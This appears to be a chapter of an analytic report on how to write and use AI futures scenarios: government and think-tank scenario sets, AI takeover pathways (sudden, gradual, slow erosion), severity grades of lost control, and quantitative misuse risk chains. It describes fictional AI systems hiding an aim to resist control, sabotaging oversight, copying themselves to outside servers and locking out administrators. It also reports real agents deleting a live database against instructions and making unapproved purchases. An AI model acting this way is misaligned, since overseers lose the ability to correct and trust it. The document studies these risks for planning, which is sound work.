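These are the scores in the narratives. An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access.

The five scenarios follow three capability trajectories. Progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, where AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. Progress continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, where AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks. Progress accelerates in Take-Off, where AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

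Scenarios on the same trajectory can still describe very different societies. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, for example, have equally capable AI. In the first, the law, social expectations and a shortage of computing power keep humans involved in most tasks, and unemployment stays stable. In the second, companies automate whole roles, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and most of the profits go abroad.

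### Two axes, fourteen dimensions and a hybrid

The two-by-two matrix is the simplest version of the method. As van den Berg and colleagues describe it, planners rank factors by importance and predictability, choose two critical uncertainties and write one scenario for each quadrant. Shell's early French trial took this form. Four worlds are easy to remember, and planners may not need to eliminate any. But two axes leave a lot out. A matrix of capability and international cooperation, for example, doesn't distinguish a world in which two companies own the best AI from one in which anybody can download it.

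Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, described the future of AI with 14 dimensions, such as the speed of take-off and who builds advanced AI first. Four dimensions had four possible conditions and ten had three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. That is too many to rate one by one, so they asked people to rate each condition instead, and received 79 surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact. They then averaged the ratings for each pair of conditions, used a program to sort 1,120 pairs into four clusters with similar scores, and wrote a future for each cluster.

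In "Emergence", the most severe of the four, a fast take-off happens outside the West during an arms race, and power-seeking AI is among the main dangers. Respondents gave a fast take-off the highest impact rating of any condition, 88 out of 100, but only 45 for likelihood. Because respondents rated impact separately from likelihood, the study kept a severe world that they thought somewhat unlikely and that an expert vote might have dropped.

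The likelihood scores can't be ordinary probabilities, because the ratings for the three possible timelines add up to 1.51 and only one timeline can come true. The scores for combinations have a similar problem. Respondents rated human-level AI at 0.51 and a competitive take-off, in which governments and companies race for advantage, at 0.55, so the pair scored 0.53, the average of the two. If those ratings were probabilities, the chance of both happening could not exceed 0.51, and it would be about 0.28 if the two were independent.

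Clustering by score also groups conditions that people rated similarly, whether or not they belong together. One future, "Accelerating Change", combines rival blocs competing for AI dominance with improving safety standards, and Kilian and colleagues concede that some of its conditions are less intuitive. The ratings are dated too. Respondents thought advanced AI was most likely to arrive in 20 to 40 years, which the study puts at 2042 to 2062. But in three of the UK's five current scenarios, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks by 2030.

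In 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, combined snapshots with histories. It reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. The team preferred factors that did not cause one another, so they dropped job losses, for example, because these largely result from how autonomous AI becomes. Nine yes-or-no questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers. The team ruled out some pairs and triplets of answers, grouped the remaining combinations into about ten worlds, wrote a year-by-year history of each and asked 20 outside experts for comments.

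The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* shows readers only two of the axes, whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. It describes five worlds with two endings each. The experts' comments helped decide the endings. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but some reviewers thought a long stand-off equally worth considering, so the arms race scenario now includes both endings.

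"Plateau", the world in which progress stalls, shows how the hybrid works. AI companies run short of good training data, investors lose interest, and in 2027 the leading company bets on one last, enormous training run. In the first ending, the run disappoints. AI shares crash, but cheap, modest AI tools spread, and by 2029 most people treat AI as an ordinary technology. In the second ending, the run succeeds. Four months later a rival releases a comparable model that anyone can download, and by December 2027 a research collective has broken the safeguards against malicious retraining. Ransomware then overwhelms shops, logistics networks and local governments.

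The split depends on whether a training run works, which no government decides. A government can still decide how well protected its hospitals and councils are by then, and the dates suggest that it has only a few months after the breakthrough to protect them. A snapshot of 2029 alone would not have shown how short that time is. Including the dated events requires a lot more writing. The project ran from August 2024 to April 2025, and even so, each world follows a single path until its endings diverge.

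| Set | Uncertainties | Combinations | Worlds written up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-by-two matrix | 2, with two ends | 4 | 4 |
| UK, 2023 | 5, with two ends | 32 | 5 |
| UK, 2026 | 6, scored 1 to 5 | 15,625 | 5 |
| Kilian and colleagues | 14, with three or four conditions | 15,116,544 | 4 |
| Centre for Future Generations | 9, yes or no | 512 | 5, with two endings each |

The number of combinations is a poor guide to the quality of a set. All of these teams ended up with four or five worlds, and each relied mainly on somebody's judgement to narrow the options. A longer list of uncertainties mainly helps a team to notice what it is leaving out.

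### What a set of snapshots shows

The form's main strength is breadth. No two of the UK's 2026 scenarios have the same score on more than one axis. One includes a stock market correction and a public that has lost enthusiasm for AI, while another includes an AI system that secretly resists its operators. The two endings of *AI 2027* have far more in common with each other.

A broad set of snapshots is useful because a policy often depends on a background condition that policymakers have stopped noticing. Suppose the UK wants to reduce AI-enabled cyberattacks by persuading developers to build better safeguards into their models. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply nearly the whole market, so the UK has only two companies to persuade, although it has little leverage over them. In Open Frontier, businesses in most of the world use Chinese models that anyone can download,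 attackers can easily remove the safeguards, and Western rules have little influence on the leading developers. Somebody working from one history with one leading company could easily miss that the plan needs a concentrated market.

The same goes for human oversight. In Slow Burn, AI makes enough mistakes that people keep checking its work, and people are still better at judgement calls. In Take-Off, people formally approve the big decisions but almost always accept recommendations that they struggle to understand. A rule requiring a human signature would protect people in Slow Burn but not in Take-Off, even though it would be in force in both.

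### Leaving out the government's own policy

The UK scenarios contain no new policies from the UK government. If a scenario already included a new AI regulator, officials could not use it to test whether to create one.

This choice made the first set gloomy. The Government Office for Science deliberately included no largely benign scenario, because most of the experts consulted thought that good outcomes would need government action. The scenarios describe what might happen if the British government did nothing before 2030, which the office itself called implausible, so anyone who reads them as forecasts will be too pessimistic. The 2026 edition added Augmented Growth partly to balance risks with opportunities.

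Augmented Growth also shows how hard the rule is to follow. Its AI is mostly safe because allies, including the EU and the Five Eyes countries (Britain among them), have agreed on safety standards. Public services have also been transformed, and in Britain the government runs most of those. An official who used this scenario to test a proposal for international safety standards would find much of the proposal already in place.

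The rule works best for a country with limited influence over AI. Other governments can still act in the scenarios. In Take-Off, for example, the leading American companies have merged into a public-private partnership, and China has nationalised its AI sector. An American official who removed American policy from that scenario would remove most of its content.

Another option is to describe the future both with and without new measures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to estimate harms over five years if governments and organisations carry on as they are, and again if they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The difference between the two answers estimates what those efforts would achieve. It can't show which particular measure would work, as the UK's scenarios are meant to.

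### Blind spots

Take-Off is the UK scenario closest to an AI takeover. By 2030 the leading AI system has developed a hidden aim to resist human control. It runs critical systems and quietly sabotages work that might limit its independence. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but its operators, under pressure from the arms race, have dismissed the concerns.

An official would want to know how much time there was to act, but the scenario doesn't date the memo or the handover of critical systems. It only dates the arrival of AI that beats human experts, to 2029. Somebody could have stopped the handover if the memo leaked first, but after the handover there was little anyone could do. In *AI 2027*, which has a similar leak, the memo comes before the decisive vote.

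The route to the end state also lacks detail. Race pressure explains in general why people ignored the danger, but not who ignored it or what evidence would have changed their minds. The UK snapshots do include some history, since writing the first set required considering what might happen between the present and 2030, and Slow Burn includes a market correction in 2028. But a route is easier to summarise than to write out in full. A snapshot dated after a long pause, for example, would have hidden the gap that the *AI 2027* team found when they tried to write out such a pause.

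Selecting scenarios can remove worlds that an analyst of catastrophe needs. The 2023 set included "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which scored 5 for capability, 5 for access and 2 for use. In 2026 the Government Office for Science merged it into Take-Off because the two overlapped. Both cover misalignment, but Take-Off scores only 2 for access. The new set therefore has no world in which the most capable AI is open to everyone, and somebody studying misuse would probably want that world most.

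The merger also removed the only world that combined very capable AI with little use of it. The office lists this as a limitation of the new set, whose scenarios generally assume that people adopt AI more as it improves, although law, culture or restricted access could prevent that. The five scenarios contain 75 of the 375 possible pairs of scores, and many of the missing 300 must be coherent.

The Centre for Future Generations is unusually open about which scenarios it cut. It left out the combination of powerful downloadable models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. That is defensible in a short set, but readers can't then use the set to judge whether open models are dangerous on balance. The team also ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would not treat AI as an urgent national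 security issue until such research existed. This is more doubtful, since governments might start racing years earlier because they expect research to be automated. Publishing each discarded combination with the reason for cutting it lets readers restore one if they disagree. A team concerned with catastrophe could also reserve one place in the set for the most severe coherent world, regardless of how the experts vote.

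A snapshot can also stop too early. In Take-Off, misaligned AI is in charge of critical systems at the end of 2030, but no catastrophe has happened. Devastating harm, including a possible threat to human existence, appears only as a possibility in a short "Outlook to 2040". A date four years away suits officials with budgets to plan, but it leaves room only for the warning signs of slower catastrophes. The Department of Health and Social Care met the same limit when it adapted three of the scenarios for its own planning, so it extended each of them further into the future. Choosing a later date from the start also has a drawback, because present facts constrain a description of 2040 much less than one of 2030.

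A set of snapshots usually comes without likelihoods. The UK office treats likelihoods as outside its scope, and the Centre for Future Generations considered adding them but left them out because it wanted readers to engage with each possibility. Five scenarios side by side can easily look equally likely. A minister who gives Take-Off a one in five chance for that reason might spend far too much or far too little on preventing it.

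Attaching a probability to each finished scenario would not solve this. If all 15,625 combinations of scores were equally likely, each would have a 0.0064 percent chance, and every detail in the narrative would lower that further. It makes more sense to ask for the probability of a group of worlds, such as all those in which AI progress accelerates before 2030. The three capability trajectories would be a natural place to start, if someone first drew clear boundaries between them.

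## Takeover scenarios

An AI takeover could happen within weeks, if a superintelligent system defeats humanity, or over fifty years, as people gradually become unnecessary to the economy. These cases need different forms of scenario, because a sudden takeover depends mostly on the order of a few events, while a gradual one may involve hardly any distinct events.

### What a takeover scenario must specify

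A takeover scenario should answer five questions:

1. How did the AI come to have its goals? If it simply obeys a general who wants to rule, the event is a coup by people and not a takeover.
2. What powers does it hold? These include money, machines, legal authority and permission to act without approval.
3. Why do people not notice, or why can't they act if they do?
4. How does control pass to the AI? It might use force, or people might hand control over one contract at a time.
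5. When does the change become irreversible?

The electricity grid story in the first section answers every question except the first. It describes how the system splits its orders to stay under the 200-megawatt limit, but not why it would want to. The UK's Take-Off scenario, which gives no date for the handover of critical systems, does not answer the last question.

The writer also has to choose how fast AI improves and how many systems take part. These choices can be made separately, though people often assume that a fast take-off means a single superintelligence and a slow one means many ordinary systems. A fast take-off could produce several powerful systems within months if a developer published its breakthrough, and in a slow one a single company could pull ahead by spending its profits on computing power.

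There are two common explanations for why an AI would try to take over. Developers may reward the wrong thing, such as reported profit, and the AI then pursues it. Or the AI may pick up an unrelated goal during training and behave well only because doing so is useful. An AI trained on the wrong reward has a reason to keep the world looking good by its own measure, which may leave people comfortable for a long time. An AI with an unrelated goal only has to make sure that people can't take back control, so it could act earlier.

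Fast and slow stories are also hard to believe for different reasons. In a fast story, the writer has to explain how an AI became so capable before anyone could react. In a slow one, people have years to react, so the writer has to explain why they keep deploying systems that are visibly causing trouble. The usual explanation is competition between companies or countries, which is convincing only if the competition in the story is fierce enough.

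### Sudden takeover

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to human extinction or irreversible decline. The standard example is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It gathers resources and stops people from switching it off, because both help it make more paperclips. In Kasirzadeh's analysis, one system causes all the disruption and can reach every important part of society, and each gain in its power makes the next easier.

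The paperclip story mostly addresses the AI's goals. It barely covers how the AI takes control or why nobody intervenes. A future history, such as the race ending of *AI 2027*, can add those details.

A history suits a sudden takeover because people can respond only if the time between the first clear warning and the point of no return is longer than the response takes. In the grid story, the government has about a month after the auditor's warning, but training 560 engineers would take years. If the system had started splitting orders earlier and the auditor had noticed in May 2030, a month before the operator closed its manual control room, the government would still have had enough engineers to run the grid by hand. The AI and the warning would have been the same.

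In a fast takeover, the warning and the point of no return may be only weeks apart, so moving either by a month can change the ending. A snapshot dated after the takeover would hide this, and so does a single history, because it shows only one order of events. A writer can show the effect of timing by listing the few events that matter most and trying them in other orders. Five events can be arranged in 120 orders, although many of these are impossible because some events depend on others. The useful orders are those in which people regain control, since they show which event has to come first.

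### Gradual takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control permanently even if no AI system ever sought power. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work. Workers have received about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. If AI does the work, workers lose most of their share, which leaves them with less to spend and less bargaining power. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies also has less reason to care what its citizens want.

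People might notice all this and still be unable to stop it. A company that keeps humans in charge loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that holds back falls behind its rivals. Fixing one institution can also weaken another. For example, if a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, households can keep spending, but they depend on the state, while the state no longer depends on their work or their taxes.

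Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of human disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich or get richer while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment is harder to recognise because crime may be falling and public services improving.

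In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes another mechanism, in which AI will widen the gap between how well we can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Trial and error works well for reducing the number of reported crimes, for example, but less well for actually preventing crime. A police force that relies on AI to bring down complaints may end up suppressing them. Investors may own ever more valuable shares while their advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money affects the world. Christiano thinks there may be no particular moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. Some countries may slow down, but they will quickly fall behind.

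The change could still become irreversible. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Christiano compared it to delegating the world's work to 100 billion new employees. Together they are much more powerful than humans, who have no other way to get the work done. If the AI systems count as people, almost everyone doing anything would oppose going back to the old arrangement.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns Kulveit and colleagues' economic argument into a flowchart. AI becomes more capable, its use spreads, people lose their jobs, and they can't afford what they need to survive. The chart gives the order of the stages but no way to tell how far along a country is. To show that, a writer needs a series of snapshots that track the same measurements.

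Kulveit and colleagues suggest several, including the shares of GDP that go to human labour and to AI, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. A series for an imaginary country might look like this:

| Indicator | 2030 | 2045 | 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP paid for human work | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| Share of tax revenue from wages and household spending | 75% | 40% | 10% |
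| Major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | 10% | 60% | 95% |
| Members of parliament who can explain a typical new law without AI | Most | Some | Almost none |
| Time needed to restore pension payments if the AI fails | 2 days | 3 months | Nobody knows |

A historian would struggle to name the year in which people in this country lost control, but the table shows that they could probably have reversed course in 2030 and had lost most of the means to do so by 2060. It also shows several changes happening together, which matters because Kulveit and colleagues expect each to speed up the others.

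The method has two weaknesses. Kulveit and colleagues treat the thresholds beyond which human influence collapses as an open research question, so nobody can yet say whether 35 percent is a safe share for labour. Christiano's argument raises a more awkward problem. If AI systems become very good at improving whatever people measure, the official indicators may look healthy long after they have stopped being informative. A practical test, such as switching off the pension system's AI for a day and timing the recovery, would probably be harder to game than a statistic.

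Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios make people far too passive. In the gradual accounts of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, Jedlička finds feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down. Societies threatened by new technology usually contain people who organise against it, so the real course of events could branch or reverse. People also act on what they expect. Customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and fear of superintelligence could likewise cause a social upheaval before anyone builds it.

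The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, and argue that a state with advanced AI could predict and prevent both. Christiano expects populist movements for reform, though badly aimed ones, and Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path includes temporary recoveries. But none of them describes a successful revolt. A writer of snapshots could easily add a measure of organised resistance and a second series in which the numbers start to improve after 2045. Working out what caused the improvement would probably be more useful to a government than more figures showing decline.

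### When slow erosion ends suddenly

Some takeover scenarios, such as the second half of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, unfold gradually for decades and then end within days. Training may happen to produce AI systems that seek influence, and these systems score well because doing good work helps them gain it. At first they make money for their owners and give sensible advice. A few fail badly, and people fix those failures. Meanwhile, society comes to rely so heavily on automated systems that it could not recover if many of them failed together. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack makes some of them fail, the disruption spreads to others, and the influence-seeking systems no longer have a reason to cooperate. Christiano also describes a bloodless version in which military leaders give an order and find that nobody carries it out.

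Kasirzadeh's accumulative type has a similar structure. Small disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse it can't recover from. Her example, "the perfect storm MISTER", effectively opens with a snapshot of 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of global wealth, the world economy has split into rival blocs, and fake content has ruined public debate. A cyberattack then cuts the power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

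However, Christiano's story ends with powerful AI systems in charge, while Kasirzadeh's ends with civilisation ruined and nobody in charge. AI helped cause the catastrophe in her story, but it isn't a takeover as defined here. She never identifies who launched the cyberattack, so readers can't tell whether better-behaved AI would have prevented it.

| Question | Sudden takeover | Gradual takeover | Slow erosion, sudden end |
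|---|---|---|---|
| Where do the AI's goals come from? | Training goes wrong in one leading system | Each system may do just what its owner asks | Training favours systems that seek influence |
| What powers does it hold? | Few at first, then many within months | Most jobs and official decisions | Much the same, across many systems |
| Why don't people stop it? | Too little time | Every step pays, and those who refuse fall behind | The systems are useful, and people fix the small failures |
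| How does control pass? | The AI outmanoeuvres or overpowers people | Institutions stop needing people | A shock makes many systems fail together |
| When is it irreversible? | At a particular event | At no obvious date | Some time before the shock |

Neither a history nor a series of snapshots is enough on its own for the last column. A history that began with the cyberattack would make it seem that better cyber defences could have saved everyone, but some other shock might have done the same damage a year later. A series of snapshots would show the growing dependence but leave out the days in which control was lost.

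A writer can combine snapshots and histories by writing a short history of the same power cut in snapshots of, say, 2030, 2035 and 2040. In 2030, engineers restore the supply within a week. In 2035, they need two months and the army's help. In 2040, the automated systems that would organise the repairs have failed too, and recovery never begins. In this example, the point of no return falls between 2035 and 2040, though nothing dramatic happens in those years.

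In the *Loss of Control Playbook*, a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) separate the same two elements. In a "state of vulnerability", AI systems have or could get enough access and capability to cause a loss of control. A "catalyst", either misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, then triggers it. They think a society that stays vulnerable is very unlikely to avoid a catalyst forever. For example, if a large enough shock has a 10 percent chance of occurring each year, a vulnerable society has a 35 percent chance of avoiding one for ten years and a 12 percent chance of avoiding one for twenty. So the snapshots deserve most of the writer's effort, and almost any plausible trigger will work for the history.

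Even a scenario of slow decline needs a plain description of its ending, including when it happens. In the comments on Christiano's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that its wording misled readers into thinking no robot armies were involved. A Vox journalist had summarised the first half as humans becoming irrelevant. Shulman argued that AI systems end up controlling military force that humans can't overcome, however they gain it. Christiano agreed that he had failed to make the end state clear. He had concentrated on the last period in which people could still act, and he expected a robot takeover soon after it, perhaps within about a year.

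### Degrees of lost control

Many takeover stories end in extinction, which tells a government little about lesser failures. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios about loss of control, but only 12 that described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its economic cost. They sorted outcomes into three grades:

- A **deviation** causes limited harm and is easy to stop. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion in losses, which they adapted from an American government threshold for events of national importance.
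- **Bounded** loss of control causes great damage, but people can eventually contain it at a high cost.
- **Strict** loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would.

Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. In one of the bounded scenarios, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, which severely slows hospitals and ports. The AI resists removal, but people manage to take the systems offline, and recovery is slow.

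Grading scenarios by severity shows that different outcomes call for different remedies. Spare equipment and trained staff would help greatly in a bounded catastrophe but not after extinction, so a planner who considers only extinction will naturally put everything into prevention. Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario planning to AI, also supports including smaller catastrophes, because they may weaken a society's ability to cope with the next threat or serve as a warning that prompts it to act. Christiano is less hopeful about warnings, because a society that is good at fixing small failures may never see a medium-sized one.

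Stix and colleagues' scale has a serious flaw because it plots severity against persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to stop, but uses the same estimate of economic cost for both. The chart therefore can't show a loss of control that is permanent but does little economic damage. They also leave out human disempowerment because it is too uncertain. Relative disempowerment may come with a booming economy, so a scale based on economic losses could register no loss.

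A scenario writer could instead grade loss of control by what people would have to do to reverse it. At the lowest grade, an engineer switches the system off. At the next, the country accepts a month of blackouts, and above that it has to rebuild a profession or fight a war. At the highest grade, people cannot regain control whatever they do. The imaginary country in the table above moves up this scale between 2030 and 2060 while its GDP grows every year.

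### Do takeover stories assume their conclusion?

A critic can object that a takeover scenario proves nothing, because the writer has already assumed an AI that is able and motivated to take over. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, gives this objection some support. It found that the papers tended to assume that AI's capabilities would grow steadily. Some also assumed that AI would become conscious or acquire a will of its own. Almost none discussed the chips, investment and politics on which AI development depends.

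The review by Bareis and colleagues covers only part of the field because they searched two academic databases in September 2024 and excluded blogs and other work without peer review, where many of the most detailed scenarios appear. *AI 2027* came out later and has a supplement on computing power, and *Gradual Disempowerment* is largely about wages, taxes and institutions. The complaint about missing background conditions fits the paperclip story much better than it fits either of these.

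The best answer to the more general objection is that a takeover scenario is conditional. An engineer mapping which villages would flood if a dam burst has to assume that it bursts, and the map is useful even though it doesn't show how strong the dam is. Similarly, a scenario can show whether people could stop an AI with certain abilities and goals, but it isn't evidence that AI will have them.

Christiano says that he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He suggests that they could be common, because influence would be useful for many different goals. But he also notes that developers improve AI gradually, so it may settle into roughly the right behaviour before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. In the comments, he adds that his median expectation is that people will solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

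A writer can also remove the AI's motive from a scenario and check whether the ending still follows. The race ending of *AI 2027* requires a misaligned AI. The outcome in *Gradual Disempowerment* does not, because the motives of companies and governments are enough to produce it, and neither do the malfunctions that Stix and colleagues describe. All of these scenarios require very capable AI, so evidence about capabilities matters to all of them, while evidence about AI motives matters mainly to *AI 2027*.

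Evidence about motives has to come from how real systems behave. Stix and colleagues describe two incidents from 2025. A coding system deleted a live database after its user told it not to change anything. OpenAI's Operator, an AI agent that uses a web browser, bought a product when its user had asked only for the cheapest option, even though OpenAI had trained it to ask before making purchases. Both incidents count as deviations and show that instructions and training don't reliably constrain an AI system, but carelessness would explain them just as well as a hidden aim would.

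Stix and colleagues focus on what people can control despite this uncertainty: where they deploy an AI system, what it can access, and what it may do without asking. An agent that lacks permission to delete a database is safer whether it is careless or hostile. Scenario writers can apply this idea by stating at each step which permission the AI used and who granted it. Readers who disagree with the writer about the AI's motives can then still learn which permissions were dangerous.

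Wei Dai, another commenter on Christiano's essay, worried that readers would fixate on one vivid story, a concern the *AI 2027* team later shared. Dai listed five other dangers, including AI-powered propaganda that leaves everyone effectively insane and a country that lets a single AI run its whole economy to gain an advantage over its rivals.

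## Misuse scenarios

Misuse scenarios are usually much shorter than takeover scenarios because criminals, terrorists and hostile governments already exist, so a writer doesn't have to explain how someone came to want to do harm. Many of these actors attempt harm and most attempts fail, so analysts tend to describe misuse with many hazard-to-harm chains. Each chain is a short ordered list of the conditions that must all be met for one hazard to cause one harm.

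A hazard is a source of danger, such as an AI model that can help to plan a cyberattack. A harm is damage that somebody actually suffers. A chain linking the two might read:

1. A criminal group gets an AI model to help it, despite the developer's safeguards.
2. The group finishes preparing an attack on a hospital's computers.
3. Neither the police nor the hospital notices in time.
4. The hospital's defences fail, and it has to turn patients away.

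The chain leaves out technical detail about the attack, which makes it safer to publish, but it still shows where the attack could be stopped. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls for every risk scenario to name the barriers that might fail. In this chain, they are the developer's safeguards, the difficulty of preparing the attack, monitoring, and the hospital's defences. A different expert can assess each barrier, and an analyst can revise the third step without changing the first. The parts of a long future history are harder to assess or revise separately. If China had failed to steal the model in *AI 2027*, for example, much of the later story would need rewriting.

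*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by actor, target and vector (the means of attack) so that the analyst can choose which chains to write. Five kinds of actor, six kinds of target and four vectors would give 120 combinations. As with snapshots, the analyst then picks the most relevant, preferably from established lists so that others can repeat the exercise.

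### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree works forwards from a cause. The analyst starts with an initiating event, such as an attempted attack, and asks at each barrier whether it holds. With invented numbers, 1,000 attempts on hospitals might go like this:

| Step | Chance of getting past it | Attempts left |
|---|---|---|
| The model helps | 50% | 500 |
| The group finishes preparing | 20% | 100 |
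| Nobody notices in time | 20% | 20 |
| The hospital's defences fail | 50% | 10 |

So 1 percent of attempts succeed. Each percentage applies only to the attempts that got past the earlier steps.

A fault tree works backwards from a harm. The analyst starts with the hospital turning patients away, asks what could cause this, and joins the causes with AND and OR. The hospital might lose its own computers AND have no working backups, OR it might lose a software supplier AND have no substitute. The analyst then looks for the "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of failures that can cause the harm. This tree has two, and the event tree above would not have led to the one involving the supplier. A bow-tie diagram combines the two methods, with a fault tree leading to a central event and an event tree leading away from it.

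Both methods come from engineering. According to Jackson and colleagues, the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of them to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail because they know its parts and what it is for. But people can use a general-purpose AI model for almost anything, so no list of its misuses will be complete.

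### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose five groups each attempt an average of two attacks a year on a hospital, and each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year. If the attempts are independent and come at random times, the chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5 percent.

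Then a developer releases a more capable model. Five more groups take an interest, each group makes three attempts a year, and the chance of finishing the preparations doubles to 40 percent. There are now 30 attempts a year, each with a 2 percent chance of success. The expected number of successes is 0.6, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45 percent.

| Number | Old model | New model | What could lower it |
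|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 5 | 10 | Arrests, and checks on who can use the best models |
| Attempts per group per year | 2 | 3 | Closing the accounts of groups caught misusing a model |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 2% | Stronger safeguards in the model, better monitoring, better hospital defences |
| Expected successes per year | 0.1 | 0.6 | Any of the above |
| Chance of at least one success in a year | 9.5% | 45% | Any of the above |
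| Damage per success | $200 million | $200 million | Faster recovery, and spare beds at nearby hospitals |

The expected number of successes rose sixfold because attempts tripled and each became twice as likely to succeed. If the developer strengthened its safeguards until an attempt's chance of success fell back to 1 percent, there would still be 0.3 expected successes a year and a 26 percent chance of at least one.

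This matters because AI companies mostly measure what their models can do. Murray and colleagues object that the companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for capability, which is only a source of risk, rather than for risk itself. In this example, a test of how much the new model helps one attacker would detect the doubling but not the tripling in attempts.

Spare beds would not change the 45 percent. But expected damage is 0.6 × $200 million = $120 million a year, and halving the damage from each attack would reduce it by as much as halving the number of attempts.

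### When attempts are not independent

The 45 percent figure holds only if the attempts succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that all 30 rely on the same flaw in software that every hospital uses, and that there is a 2 percent chance that the flaw works. Either all 30 attempts succeed or none do. The expected number of successes is still 0.6, and the chance of at least one falls from 45 percent to 2 percent. But if the flaw works, 30 hospitals close in the same year, which would overwhelm a government that had prepared for one closure.

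Attackers also learn from failure. Touzet and colleagues point out that after 100 failures an attacker designs the next attempt differently, so a model that gives every attempt the same chance of success will underestimate the risk that one eventually succeeds. For example, if the chance of success were 2 percent for each of the first ten attempts, 3 percent for each of the next ten and 4 percent for each of the last ten, the expected number of successes would be 0.9, and the chance of at least one would be about 60 percent.

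The steps within a chain can depend on one another too. In the event tree for the old model, the group has a 20 percent chance of finishing its preparations and then a 20 percent chance of going unnoticed, so a 4 percent chance of both. But groups skilled enough to finish their preparations may also be skilled enough to go unnoticed. If the same skill fully determines both, the chance of getting past both steps is 20 percent, and the chance that an attempt succeeds rises from 1 percent to 5 percent.

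Jackson and colleagues, whose report draws on a workshop with 22 experts, find that most current risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. Modelling these links is laborious, because five quantities form 10 pairs and ten form 45, and this is a good reason to keep chains short.

### From chains to estimates

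Murray and colleagues turn chains into estimates in six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Break each one down into the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage.
3. Estimate these numbers for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of how much AI helps, such as scores on a test of hacking skill.
5. Ask experts how a given score would change each number.
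6. Combine the answers.

In the fifth step, the experts give a most likely value and a range. A computer then draws values from these ranges thousands of times and calculates the damage each time. If experts in the worked example put the chance of success with the new model between 0.5 and 8 percent, the chance of at least one successful attack would range from 14 to 91 percent. Giving only the single figure of 45 percent would therefore have been badly misleading.

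The same research group has applied the method to cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues report that AI increased the estimated risk across the types of attack studied. In some scenarios it made attackers more capable, while in others it let them attack more often or let less skilled people take part. These results are judgements by human experts and by language models playing experts, not direct observations. Using language models is cheap, but relying on AI to estimate the danger of AI is somewhat circular.

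Nobody can check the estimates for catastrophes against real catastrophes, since the risk models exist to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a chain instead. Researchers can give novices access to an AI model, set them a harmless hacking challenge, and compare the results with the experts' predictions for that step. The third step of the method will also get harder as AI spreads, because there will be fewer attacks made without AI to use as a baseline.

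Any set of chains leaves some out, so the total tends to be a lower bound. A lower bound can help a government choose between safeguards, and two risk models with different estimates of total damage may rank the safeguards in the same order. But a lower bound can't show that an AI model is safe enough to release.

### Separating the writers from the underwriters

*Dark Speculation* addresses the problem of missing chains and gives scenario writing to one team and estimation to another. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. Each new scenario moves an event from the third group to the second, where underwriters, the people who price insurance, can estimate how often it would happen and what it would cost.

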